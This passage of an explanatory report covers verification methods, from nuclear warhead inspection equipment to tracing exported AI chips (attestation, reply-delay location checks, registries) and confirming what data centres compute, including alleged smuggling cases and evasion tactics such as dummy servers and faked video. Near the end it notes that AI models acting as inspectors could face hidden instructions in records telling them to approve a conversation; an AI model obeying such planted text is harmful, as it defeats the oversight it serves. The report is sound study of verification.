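Brotz suggests checking each stage of development instead of only the finished device. The parties first agree on a list of functions, then compare the circuit diagram with the list, the connections with the diagram, and the layout of the circuit board with the connections. Once they trust a piece of software, they can easily check an installed copy by comparing it with the trusted one bit by bit or by its hash. The earlier comparisons are harder because the parties must work out what a design can do, and Brotz notes that many of the necessary tools are still experimental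 or do not exist.

### Who builds the equipment

An inspector who builds the device herself has good reason to trust its readings, but the host then has to search it for hidden transmitters and memory. If the device has measured something secret, the host may refuse to let her take it away, and then she can't check afterwards whether anyone tampered with it.

If the host builds the device, the host's secrets are safer but the inspector has less reason to believe the result. In the 2009 British-Norwegian exercise, the host supplied all the equipment for the secure area, and its staff took the measurements while the inspectors watched. Shortly before use, the inspectors marked the host's seals with glitter in adhesive, a simple form of reflective-particle tag. They later compared photographs of the glitter using their own software in an office outside the secure area. The glitter cost little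 and made it much harder for the host to swap a seal. For the rest of the equipment, the teams assumed that authentication had taken place, although NORSAR describes it as vital in a real inspection.

Commercial equipment can also be tampered with. Brotz argues that it should count as the host's equipment if the host was the last party to have sole control of it. The host could buy an unmodified camera from an ordinary shop and alter it before the inspector arrives.

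Britain and Norway built their information barrier together because they assumed that neither side would trust it otherwise. They also expected that complex equipment would be hard to authenticate and that, even if engineers succeeded, they would struggle to convince non-technical decision-makers, so the partners kept the design simple (UK–Norway Initiative, 2009). The version for plutonium has a small 8-bit processor, and the partners have published its software and circuit diagrams (Kütt and Glaser, 2019, *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*).

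Publishing the design lets anyone look for flaws in it, but cannot show that a particular unit follows it. The processor is also a commercial product that neither government made. Joint development is slow, too. The collaboration began in 2007, and eight years later the barrier was still a research tool.

### Random selection

Random selection can help show whether a unit is genuine. The host supplies several identical units, and the inspector randomly chooses one to use and others to take apart.

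Suppose the host supplies ten devices, and the inspector uses one and takes four others apart. The host cheats successfully only if the device in use is doctored and the four taken apart are all genuine. If the host has doctored one device, its chance of success is 10 per cent. If it has doctored two, its chance is about 11 per cent, the highest possible, but the inspector has a 67 per cent chance of finding a doctored device among the four. With five doctored devices, the host's chance of success falls to 2 per cent.

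The same method can protect the host. If the inspector supplies the devices, the host can choose which one to install and which to examine for hidden transmitters.

These odds hold only if an examination always detects tampering. If all ten units contain the same well-hidden switch, the inspector's choice makes no difference. Random selection also requires spare units and a laboratory, and both sides must watch the chosen unit from selection to use. The British and Norwegian teams failed to do this with their seals in 2010.

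### Vintage processors

Kütt and Glaser tried to make a device simple enough to examine completely. They based their information barrier on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, while modern processors have billions. Other researchers have reconstructed the chip's full circuit diagram from detailed photographs, and one project has built a copy from individual transistors. An inspector therefore has an unusually good reference to compare the processor against.

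The processor's age is another advantage. Its designers in the 1970s are very unlikely to have hidden a function in it that could defeat a warhead inspection using equipment nobody had yet planned. Old processors are also so slow and limited that hiding additional software on them would be difficult.

The prototype uses the template method. It records about 262,000 gamma rays, groups them into twelve energy ranges and compares the count in each range (M) with the count in the template (T):

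χ² = Σ (M − T)² / T

If the template has 10,000 counts in one range and the new object has 10,100, that range adds 1 to the total, and chance could easily explain the difference. A count of 10,500 would add 25. The parties would agree beforehand on the highest total at which an object passes. A measurement would take two to three minutes at the count rate Kütt and Glaser expect about a metre from a treaty item.

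In tests, the old computer produced spectra essentially as good as those from a modern system and could distinguish small differences. The tests used weak laboratory sources, such as sodium-22 and caesium-137, so they showed that the computer could do the calculation but not that it could recognise a warhead.

A hidden function could also be outside the processor, in one of the two circuit cards that Kütt and Glaser designed to power the detector and turn its pulses into numbers. They published the circuit diagrams and suggested replacing the ready-made power supply with simpler parts. Somebody could also put a new chip inside an old case, so inspectors would still need to open a random sample.

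### Separate processors for each side

No information barrier has yet fully satisfied both sides. Kütt and Glaser wrote that, after thirty years of research, nobody had demonstrated a system that a host would allow to measure secret objects and whose results an inspector would trust with high confidence. Designers had often promised simplicity but used complex parts, and one American prototype ran on Windows XP.

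The difficulty extends beyond nuclear inspections. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* quotes a review that found no accepted method for proving that an electronic system has no vulnerabilities. It also describes a demonstration in which researchers changed a chip's behaviour by altering the distribution of impurities in its silicon. They added no circuits and left the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the change.

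Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore proposes that rival states each use their own processor and compare the results, instead of looking for one they can both trust. The paper is a working draft that invites criticism, and it describes a design for AI data centres rather than a finished system.

An inspector's computer in the host's data centre could send her hashes of the host's records through an optical fibre, but the host might fear that it will also send secrets. A passive splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, divides the light so that the host receives a copy of everything the inspector receives. The host calculates the hashes on its own computer and checks that the message contains those hashes and nothing else. The inspector trusts the hashes because her own computer produced them, so neither side has to trust the other's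 processor.

Both sides must trust the splitter, but it contains no electronics and they can inspect it under a microscope. Cankaya suggests making such parts easy to replace, so that either side can take one to a laboratory at short notice.

The inspector's computer could still hide information in the timing of its signals or in properties of the light that the host does not measure. To prevent this, the host passes the message through a relay that turns it into an electrical signal and then into new light with new timing. A second splitter sends a copy of the relayed message back to the inspector's computer, which checks that the relay has not changed it.

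A similar comparison could protect the examination of secret records. In an isolated room, a computer from each side would run the same test on the same records. A result could leave the room only if both computers produced it. If the host's computer falsely approved a forbidden computation, the inspector's computer would produce a different result, and neither result would leave the room.

Disagreement itself can leak information, however. The inspector's computer could be rigged to give a wrong answer so that no result appears, and the missing result would carry one bit of information. Ten such faults could carry ten bits, enough to distinguish 1,024 possible messages. Cankaya therefore proposes that the parties investigate if faults exceed a set limit. A mismatch alone would not show that anyone had cheated, because a software error or a cosmic ray striking a chip could also cause one.

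Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, apply these ideas to a gateway for all the data entering and leaving a data centre. Some steps need random numbers that neither side can control. The two sides can generate them with a cryptographic coin flip, in which each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and then they combine the two. The paper estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes another system in which neither side needs to trust the other's hardware.

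These designs require both sides to trust fewer parts, but they still depend on physical security. Guards and sensors would have to prevent hidden cables or radios from bypassing the gateway. Each state would also need processors it trusted, and Cankaya warns that securing the supply of some components could take years. The method would be harder to use on a warhead, because the inspector's processor would need access to the secret measurements and might then have to stay in the host's building permanently.

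### Staged and synthetic video

An inspector can also visit a site by video. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, considers this as a way for the United States to check that exported chips are where the buyer says they are. An auditor would direct someone on site to walk through with a camera. This would be cheaper than a physical visit, but Avellar warns that the host could more easily stage the scene or use AI to fake the video feed.

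A digital signature from a sealed camera gives only partial protection. The host could put a screen in front of the lens, and the camera would sign a recording of whatever the screen showed. A video from the host's own phone gives even less assurance, because the host controls the software that produces it.

Unpredictable requests make it harder to pass off an old recording as live video. The auditor could ask the person holding the camera to write down a random number, place it beside a particular rack and turn off some of the lights. Software that generates video quickly enough might still produce a convincing response. The auditor can make this harder by comparing the video with evidence the software does not control, such as her photographs from an earlier visit or power meter readings from when the lights go off.

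None of this would detect real chips that the host had borrowed for the inspection. If an owner has 1,000 chips but declares 1,000 at each of two sites, it could move them from one site to the other between video calls. To catch this, the auditor could call both sites at once and ask to see chips whose serial numbers she picks during the call.

Avellar recommends combining video with other methods. Automated checks of chip locations could cover many sites, and anything unusual could lead to a video call or a physical inspection. Random visits would also discourage faked video. If auditors visited one site in ten soon after its video inspection, an owner who had faked the video at five sites would have about a 41 per cent chance of a visit to at least one of them.

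## Tracing AI chips in data centres abroad

An inspector who wants to see an exported chip, in person or on video, first needs a list of the chips that should be at the site. No international body keeps such a list. Most practical experience with these checks comes from the United States, which licenses exports of advanced AI chips and tries to stop them reaching China. The inspector is therefore usually the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) or the company that sold the chips. The host is a foreign customer that accepts checks to buy the chips, and its government gains no right to inspect American data centres in return.

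### From the factory to the rack

A chip registry would record every chip at the factory and again whenever it changed hands, much like the custody record of a plutonium container. Several parties would report to the registry, so one party's false claim could conflict with another's report.

| Step | What the registry would record | False claim that an inspector could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Serial number and public key of each good chip; number scrapped | Good chips failed testing, at a rate far above normal |
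| Sale | Buyer, its owners and any export licence | A shell company is an established cloud provider |
| Shipment | Serial numbers sent and serial numbers received | All 1,000 chips arrived, when the carrier delivered 900 |
| Installation | Site, and a first signed reply from each chip | A counterfeit is a genuine chip |
| Operation | Results of counts and location checks | Chips are still on site after the owner has moved them |
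| Repair | Serial numbers of the faulty chip and its replacement | A chip is at the maker's workshop, when the maker never received it |
| Disposal | Return to the maker, or destruction before a witness | The owner scrapped a chip that later replies from elsewhere |

Chips are separate objects, so a full count should match the registry exactly. In this respect they are easier to account for than plutonium, because a thief cannot hide the loss of a chip in measurement error.

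The registry is much weaker if the parties conspire. If a seller reports shipping 1,000 chips and a buyer working with smugglers reports receiving them, the records agree even if the chips are on their way to China. An inspector then needs evidence from the chips themselves.

Owners can also use repairs and disposal to hide diverted chips. If 3 per cent of an owner's 100,000 chips normally fail each year, it can plausibly explain 3,000 missing chips, and it could sell working ones while reporting them as scrap. The rules could keep each chip on the owner's account until the maker receives it or an auditor sees it destroyed.

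### The signing key inside the chip

Anyone can move a serial-number label from one box to another, but recent AI chips also contain a private key, built in by the maker, that should never leave the chip. The maker signs a certificate vouching for the matching public key.

To check a chip, the inspector's computer sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key, and the computer checks the signature against the certificate. Because the number is new each time, the host cannot replay an old reply. The chip can also sign a hash of its firmware, the built-in software that controls it, so the inspector can see whether anyone has changed it.

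This form of remote attestation would expose a counterfeit, or an old chip carrying a new chip's label, because neither could produce the right signature. But someone who extracted the chip's key could imitate the chip on another machine. Deriving the key from a physical unclonable function, which identifies a circuit by its manufacturing variations, could make the key harder to extract.

A valid signature shows that the chip is working somewhere, but not that it is in the building. A host could install dummy servers in Malaysia that forward each random number to the real chips in China and pass back their signatures. But forwarding adds a delay that the inspector can measure.

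### Location by reply delay

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a system of trusted "landmark" servers at known places. A landmark server sends a chip the random number and times its signed reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so the reply time limits how far away the chip can be:

greatest distance = signal speed × reply time / 2

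Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 6 milliseconds is at most 600 km away. Radio links carry signals at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious inspector would use a limit of 900 km.

If a chip replied to a server in Singapore within 13 milliseconds, either distance limit would rule out mainland China, since even the Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km away. But a 900 km circle around Singapore includes all of peninsular Malaysia and much of Sumatra, so this measurement could not show which country the chip was in, let alone which building. Replies to several landmark servers would narrow the area.

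Delay checks work less well near a border. China is about 2,400 km from Abu Dhabi at its nearest point, so a reply within 16 milliseconds would rule it out. Iran, which is also under an American arms embargo, is about 230 km away across the Gulf, so the reply would have to arrive within about 1.5 milliseconds to rule it out.

A host can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem nearer as long as the key has not left the chip. If smugglers extracted the key and loaded it into a computer beside the landmark server, that computer could reply in place of a chip in China.

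The time a chip spends signing also raises the strict limit on its distance, by 1,500 km if signing takes 10 milliseconds. The inspector could subtract the usual signing time, but then a host that found a way to sign 5 milliseconds faster could make the chip seem up to 750 km nearer.

Satellite positioning is a poor substitute for delay checks because its signals are too weak to pass through data-centre walls and are easy to fake. Delay checks have worked in a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips, with ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks. This supports the basic method, but it does not show how often chips in a large fleet in daily use would reply late or not at all.

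Avellar points out that delay checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, because a chip in a crate cannot reply. A chip that does not reply might be in storage, broken, switched off or stolen. An agreement could set a deadline for the first reply, perhaps 60 days after shipment, and let the inspector ask to see any chip that missed it.

### Counting chips in person

An inspector can query 100,000 chips over a network but would struggle to physically inspect them all. She can instead check a random sample, following the sampling rule for containers. If 1 per cent of the chips are missing, 300 random checks have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip, because the chance that every check finds a chip in place is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. If only 0.1 per cent are missing, she needs about 2,950 checks for the same confidence.

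These figures hold only if she picks the chips independently. AI chips often come eight to a server, and smugglers tend to move whole servers. If she opens 38 servers and counts all 304 chips inside, she has made only 38 independent checks, and her chance of finding a gap falls to about 32 per cent. To keep a 95 per cent chance, she must visit about 300 different servers.

Such visits are expensive, and Avellar recommends saving them for high-risk exports. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in the 2027 financial year, but Avellar expects BIS would still be short of resources. Private auditors could do some of the work, but BIS has no system for accrediting them. A recent criminal case shows why it might need one.

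### Smuggling through third countries

Smugglers usually import chips legally into a country such as Malaysia through a shell company or distributor, according to Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research group. They then relabel the chips and send them to China, and the shell company disappears. Grunewald told Transformer that shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

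In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer, including its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, with conspiring to divert servers to China. Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China* describes the alleged route: the company shipped servers, often assembled in the United States, through its Taiwanese facilities to a buyer in Southeast Asia, and brokers then moved them on to China. Prosecutors put the sales to that buyer at $2.5 billion since 2024.

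According to *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* (Scannell, 2026), the indictment also alleges that the group deceived auditors by setting up non-working dummy servers in a rented warehouse while the real ones travelled to China. Surveillance cameras recorded people using hair dryers to remove labels so that they could put serial numbers on the dummies. One defendant sent photographs and videos of the dummies to an auditor who, prosecutors say, was elsewhere enjoying entertainment that the buyer had paid for.

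If these allegations are true, checking labels would not have exposed the dummies. Requesting signed replies would have, unless the dummies could forward messages to the real chips, and timing the replies would have made forwarding much harder to hide. Neither signed replies nor timing helps if the auditor can accept a photograph instead.

One defendant, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Liaw denies the charges, and the third defendant was still at large when prosecutors announced the case. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which says that the alleged conduct broke its rules and that it is cooperating.

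Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people in August 2026 for allegedly helping to forge documents that hid exports of AI servers to China. Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026) reports that they included a senior Nvidia manager and two Super Micro employees. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an alleged plan to send chips through Thailand. These are allegations, but they suggest that a registry should not rely on reports from a single company's staff.

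The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, shows how hard it is for outsiders to settle a dispute about where chips went. C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, linked Megaspeed to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The purchases alone were not evidence of smuggling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Nvidia had studied Megaspeed's installations and "counted every one" of the chips.

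On 23 November, the US Commerce Department nevertheless added Megaspeed to its Entity List, which restricts what American exporters can sell to listed companies. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the company already faced allegations of supplying restricted chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. To test Huang's statement, an outsider would need the serial numbers, the dates of the counts and a way to confirm that the chips had not been moved afterwards.

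### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia already has a commercial system that could supply some of this evidence. The company introduced its Fleet Intelligence software in 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026, describing it as a tool for monitoring and optimising large groups of chips (NVIDIA, 2026). A customer installs a program on its servers, which collects data about the chips and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. The program cannot switch chips off or change how they behave.

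Nvidia's software was optional for customers when it was first announced. Jacobs judged in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it was unlikely to curb smuggling because smugglers could decline to use it. In 2026 Nvidia reportedly began requiring Southeast Asian cloud companies to use the software if they wanted to become official partners.

On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States. They will have to use the software to confirm the identity and location of their chips during BIS audits. Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery. The software covers more than 100,000 chips so far, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for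 companies that refuse.

TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not given a start date or explained how auditors will confirm a location. The Fleet Intelligence software can cryptographically confirm a chip's identity on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It also supports the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but cannot confirm those chips' identities this way.

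The coverage figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many chips are outside the system. The new rule also applies to customers that Nvidia can identify. A shell company that resells its chips within weeks may never install the software. The useful signal would then be that chips Nvidia knows it sold are missing from the system, and someone would have to investigate each case.

### The United Arab Emirates

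When President Trump visited the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in May 2025, the two countries announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus there. Later that year the Trump administration approved exports of Nvidia's most powerful chips to the UAE, including to G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. The Commerce Department made the approval conditional on security and reporting requirements, but its announcement did not explain how officials would check that these were met.

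In February 2026, G42 published its "intent to develop and implement" a system for securing American chips in its data centres, according to Combs in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*. Jacob Helberg, an American under-secretary of state, told a congressional committee that the system would use cryptographic tracking and checks on end users. He described it as a voluntary pilot that could give American policymakers "total transparency" about whether anyone was using G42's clusters improperly.

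That claim is stronger than the methods support. Signed replies and delay checks could give good evidence that the declared chips are in the Gulf, but they cannot show who is renting the chips. American officials would have to rely on G42's customer records and would need some way to test them.

In July the Commerce Department gave G42 licence-free access to advanced chips until April 2027. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) calls this a significant relaxation of controls and says it is unclear what the United States got in return. Individual licences let the department attach conditions to one shipment and refuse the next. Without them, the department's influence depends more on the conditions of the general permission and on whether it renews that permission in April.

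American officials can enter a building in the UAE only with the consent of the Emirati authorities or under terms that G42 has accepted in exchange for chips. The permission to export is in force, but the tracking system is voluntary, and neither G42 nor the US government appears to have published evidence that it is running, such as the number of chips it covers or the result of a check. Nvidia's new requirement for foreign neoclouds may change this if it applies to G42's cloud business.

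In 2024 the Commerce Department created the Data Center Validated End User programme, which let foreign data centres apply for approval in advance. American exporters could then ship chips to approved centres without individual licences. In exchange, applicants had to disclose their customers and security arrangements, report regularly and accept on-site reviews by American officials. In January 2025 the Biden administration made the programme part of a wider set of chip rules, which the Trump administration has since scrapped.

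Both arrangements let a trusted buyer avoid repeated licence applications. The 2024 programme made inspection a condition of entry, whereas G42 announced its tracking plan voluntarily, months after winning approval for its chips. Vetting a data centre in advance shows only that the site was suitable on the day of the decision, so evidence about the chips' later history has to come from the reports and visits.

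### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make some form of tracing compulsory. Reports differ on whether the proposed Chip Security Act requires location technology, partly because its text has changed. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* summarises the bill that Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025 as requiring security mechanisms that implement location verification. A version from August 2025, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), also required a mechanism that "permits location verification".

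The later text is looser. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which he offered to the annual defence bill in June, would require a mechanism that enables "reliable verification" of whether somebody has illegally diverted an exported chip. The Commerce Department could choose among several mechanisms:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic statements by an American or other reliable company that all the chips are accounted for
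- location checks by reply delay, using a landmark server
- other methods that give significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

The bill's "attestations" are statements by companies, not signatures from chips. The department could therefore meet the requirement without any location technology. It could also set different rules for different regions and companies.

The text does not direct the department to require kill switches, which disable chips remotely, or physical changes to chips for location checks. It would allow but not require the department to keep a registry of exported chips, their locations and their current users, and to demand the information needed to maintain it. The department would have 270 days to propose rules and a year to finish them.

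*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises a similar version of the bill that a House committee approved in March by 42 votes to none. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so a smuggler could prepare for them. This is a serious weakness, given the dummy servers alleged in the Super Micro case. Rehman also wants the registry to be compulsory, partly because it could later help to verify a treaty.

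The text became weaker in at least one place between March and June. The March version said that the final rule "includes" a duty to report when a mechanism fails to confirm that nobody has diverted a chip, but the June version says that it "may include" one. Without such a duty, a company could notice that 1,000 chips had stopped replying and have no obligation under the Act to tell the government.

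Eastland reported, citing unnamed sources, that by early December congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs had agreed to attach the Act to the final defence bill. The report describes a requirement for "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that the Act still allows a choice of methods. The final text was not yet public, and both chambers still had to pass the bill.

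### Feasibility, security, privacy and cost

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Act in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports his account, which Nvidia had not confirmed. Two and a half weeks later, Nvidia announced that it would require location checks of its foreign neocloud customers. The announcement makes it hard to argue that the technology is infeasible, but it is little evidence of how well the technology resists a skilled smuggler.

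Nvidia has also warned that kill switches and backdoors (secret access routes) would make its chips less secure. Delay checks need neither, since the chip only has to sign a number. But someone has to maintain the software that answers the landmark server, and a flaw in it could let attackers in. The June text therefore does not direct the Commerce Department to require anything that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity.

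The privacy risk depends on what the system collects. A delay check reveals a chip's identity and rough distance but nothing about the data it is processing. Fleet Intelligence collects much more, including how hard each chip is working, how much power it draws and how it uses its memory. A rival could use these records to estimate when a developer trained a model and how large the run was. A foreign government might accept the delay check but refuse to send the more detailed records to an American company.

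Estimates of the cost are low but incomplete. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Commerce Department would need ten more staff, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031, and that private companies would spend less than $214 million a year supplying information. That figure excludes what exporters that need a licence would spend on the security mechanisms, because the office does not count licence conditions as a mandate.

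The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimates that a firmware update for delay checks might cost less than $1 million. It suggests using 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. These sums are small compared with the $2.5 billion of servers in a single alleged smuggling scheme. The estimate excludes the staff needed to investigate chips that fail to reply, which could be the larger expense.

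Some critics fear that tracking would push foreign buyers towards Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Transformer noted in 2025 that Huawei was still far behind in quality and scale, which limits the risk for now. The June text would let the Commerce Department waive the requirements only if it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security. It would also have to find that its existing export-control powers had not dealt adequately with the problems caused by large numbers of foreign chips outside the rules.

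### Remote customers

Instead of buying smuggled chips, a Chinese developer can rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia. Every chip there can pass its count and location check even though the developer using it could not legally have imported it.

The Commerce Department's restrictions on such rentals address part of this problem. Since 19 November, they have required a licence for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and some other countries, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). An operator may also need a licence to start serving such a customer with chips it already has.

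To enforce this, inspectors have to know who the customer is. Avellar recommends that exporters use software to search company filings for hidden owners, and compare a buyer's declared use of the chips with its actual business. Cloud companies could run the same comparison on their customers. A medical start-up that rents 10,000 chips but has three employees and no products would stand out. These checks work best before a sale or rental begins, and a well-documented front company might still pass them.

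## Confirming what a data centre computed

Counts and location checks can show that 10,000 chips are in the declared building, but not what they have computed. An inspector walking past the racks could not tell whether the chips had been used that month to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. Inspectors therefore need evidence of the computation itself, and most methods for collecting it are designs or laboratory prototypes.

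*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors must confirm both that the declared work was what the host says it was and that the host has done no other large-scale work. The host could run undeclared work either on spare capacity at a known data centre or in a hidden one.

### The compute balance

To look for undeclared work at a known site, inspectors can adapt the nuclear material balance. They estimate how much computation the chips did and compare it with the total for the declared jobs:

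total computation = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is well below 100 per cent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If a site has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and runs them at 40 per cent utilisation for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds), they will perform about 10^25 operations. If the host declares 6 × 10^24 for training a model, 3 × 10^24 for answering customers and 1 × 10^24 for experiments, the declared amounts match that total.

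The weak point is the utilisation rate. If the inspector knows only that it was between 35 and 45 per cent, the true total could be from 9.1 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25 operations. A host whose chips ran at 45 per cent could declare only enough jobs to account for 35 per cent and hide 2.6 × 10^24 operations, about a week's work for the whole site. The uncertainty is 12.5 per cent either way, whereas the IAEA expects errors of about 1 per cent of throughput at a plutonium reprocessing plant.

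A host could also exaggerate how much computation a declared job needed and use the difference for something else. Inspectors could repeat part of the job to see how much it needs, but they would still have to decide whether the original program was inefficient by accident or on purpose. Baker and colleagues list estimating a job's best achievable utilisation, and the power it should use, among the open research problems.

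### Measuring electricity use

Sensors on the power supply could narrow the uncertainty, because different kinds of work draw electricity in different patterns. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe around a cable supplying one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A detection program trained on the patterns of permitted work (answering requests and sitting idle) then flagged anything that looked different.

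The program flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When it ran continuously, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, typically within three seconds. Earlier programs, which had learned from labelled examples of both training and other work, were much less reliable against some disguises missing from those examples.

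The program also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. A single alarm is a poor basis for estimating a rate, but if the same rate held for each of 10,000 chips, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 false alarms an hour.

The experiment used one chip and a very small model, and Kimpson did not test a host that adjusts its disguise to defeat the detector. The method also depends on an honest recording of permitted work. If the host secretly trains a model during that recording, the program may treat training as normal and later miss it, with no sign of a fault. Even a perfect detector of this kind would show only that a chip was training a model, not which model or why.

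### Attestation and enclaves

Remote attestation, which can confirm a chip's identity and firmware, can also cover the rest of its software. In a measured start-up, the machine hashes each program before running it and combines that hash with the ones before it:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next program)

If the firmware, the operating system and the AI software load in turn, the final value depends on all three and on their order. The chip signs this value together with the inspector's random number, as in an identity check, and the inspector compares the value with the one that the approved software should produce.

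This confirms which software started, but general-purpose AI software can train almost any model. To learn what the software then did, the inspector needs a record of the model and data it used. An enclave, or trusted execution environment, could produce one. It is an isolated part of a processor that protects the code and data inside it, even from the machine's owner. It could sign a statement that a program with one hash had processed data with another hash, without revealing the program or the data.

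Nvidia's H100 has an enclave on the AI chip itself, whereas some other vendors' enclaves mainly protect the ordinary processor beside it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that enclaves need more research before governments can rely on them for this purpose. It quotes an earlier judgement that detailed verification is "currently not possible without directly observing customer code or data", although the technology is getting closer.

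The inspector also has to trust whoever vouches for the signing key, which for an H100 is Nvidia, an American company. A Chinese inspector would have to believe that Nvidia had kept no copy of the key, had built no backdoor into the chip, and would refuse if the US government asked for help. An American inspector would have the same doubts about a chip from Huawei. Cankaya thinks rival states are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone the vendors' own governments. Researchers have also broken some commercial enclaves, so even an honest vendor's assurance could be wrong.

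### Taps, records and recomputation

The design in Cankaya's 2026 working draft gives each side its own processors and does not rely on any vendor's assurance. Network taps hash all the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips. The host keeps the data, and the inspector receives only the hashes, which commit the host to its records. The inspector later picks some of the hashes at random, and computers belonging to each side check the matching records in a sealed environment inside the data centre.

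The equipment should work with existing AI chips and take weeks or months to install. Cankaya wants it to cost less than 10 per cent of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to translate a private letter.

1. The request travels through a tapped cable to a group of a few hundred chips, and the translation comes back the same way. The tap copies everything on the cable, including other customers' requests and files that staff are loading.
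2. The tap hashes the data in small batches without interpreting it. The letter and its translation happen to fall within hashes 5,001 to 5,040, which go to both the inspector and the host. The host recomputes them to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else.
3. The host stores the data and writes an entry in its log. The entry states that these hashes cover one request and its reply, and names the model and settings that produced the reply.
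4. Three weeks later, the inspector's random selection includes hash 5,017. Her challenge enters the sealed environment through a link that carries data in only one direction.
5. The host supplies the stored data and the log entry. Each side's computer hashes the data again and compares the result with the hash from three weeks earlier.
6. Each computer has the translation generated again from the same letter, model and settings, and compares it with the stored one. It also checks the work against the agreement's rules, such as whether the model is on the approved list.
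7. If the computers reach the same verdict, it leaves the environment. When there is no violation, the inspector learns only that hash 5,017 passed. She never sees the letter.

Generating the translation again takes a powerful AI chip, and perhaps neither side fully trusts that chip. The design therefore gives it the letter but not the stored translation, so a doctored chip cannot copy the expected answer. A simpler computer, which its owner trusts, compares the two translations.

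If the host cannot produce data that matches the hash, it fails the check. If the new translation differs from the stored one, the host may have lied about the model, or there may be a technical fault.

Some rules are much harder to check than others. A computer can easily compare a model's hash with an approved list, but deciding whether a conversation helped someone plan a cyberattack takes judgement. Cankaya suggests using AI models as inspectors for such questions. These models would have to resist instructions hidden in the records they read, such as a sentence added by a user telling the AI inspector to approve the conversation.

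### Work that never crosses the tap

A tap at the edge of a data centre does not prevent hidden work inside it, as Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge about their own gateway. The gateway aims to stop the results of such work from leaving unnoticed. A host that secretly trained a model would have to either leave it on the monitored chips or send it out through a tapped cable, where a later check might find it.

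The inspector could make the second option harder by having the host fill all the memory with random data. She would then ask for randomly chosen pieces of it and time the replies. A machine that had kept a hidden model would have no room for some of the random data, and fetching it from elsewhere would take longer. Cankaya estimates that filling the working memory of a group of chips would take tens of minutes and filling its drives hours. Nobody appears to have shown that timing over a network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

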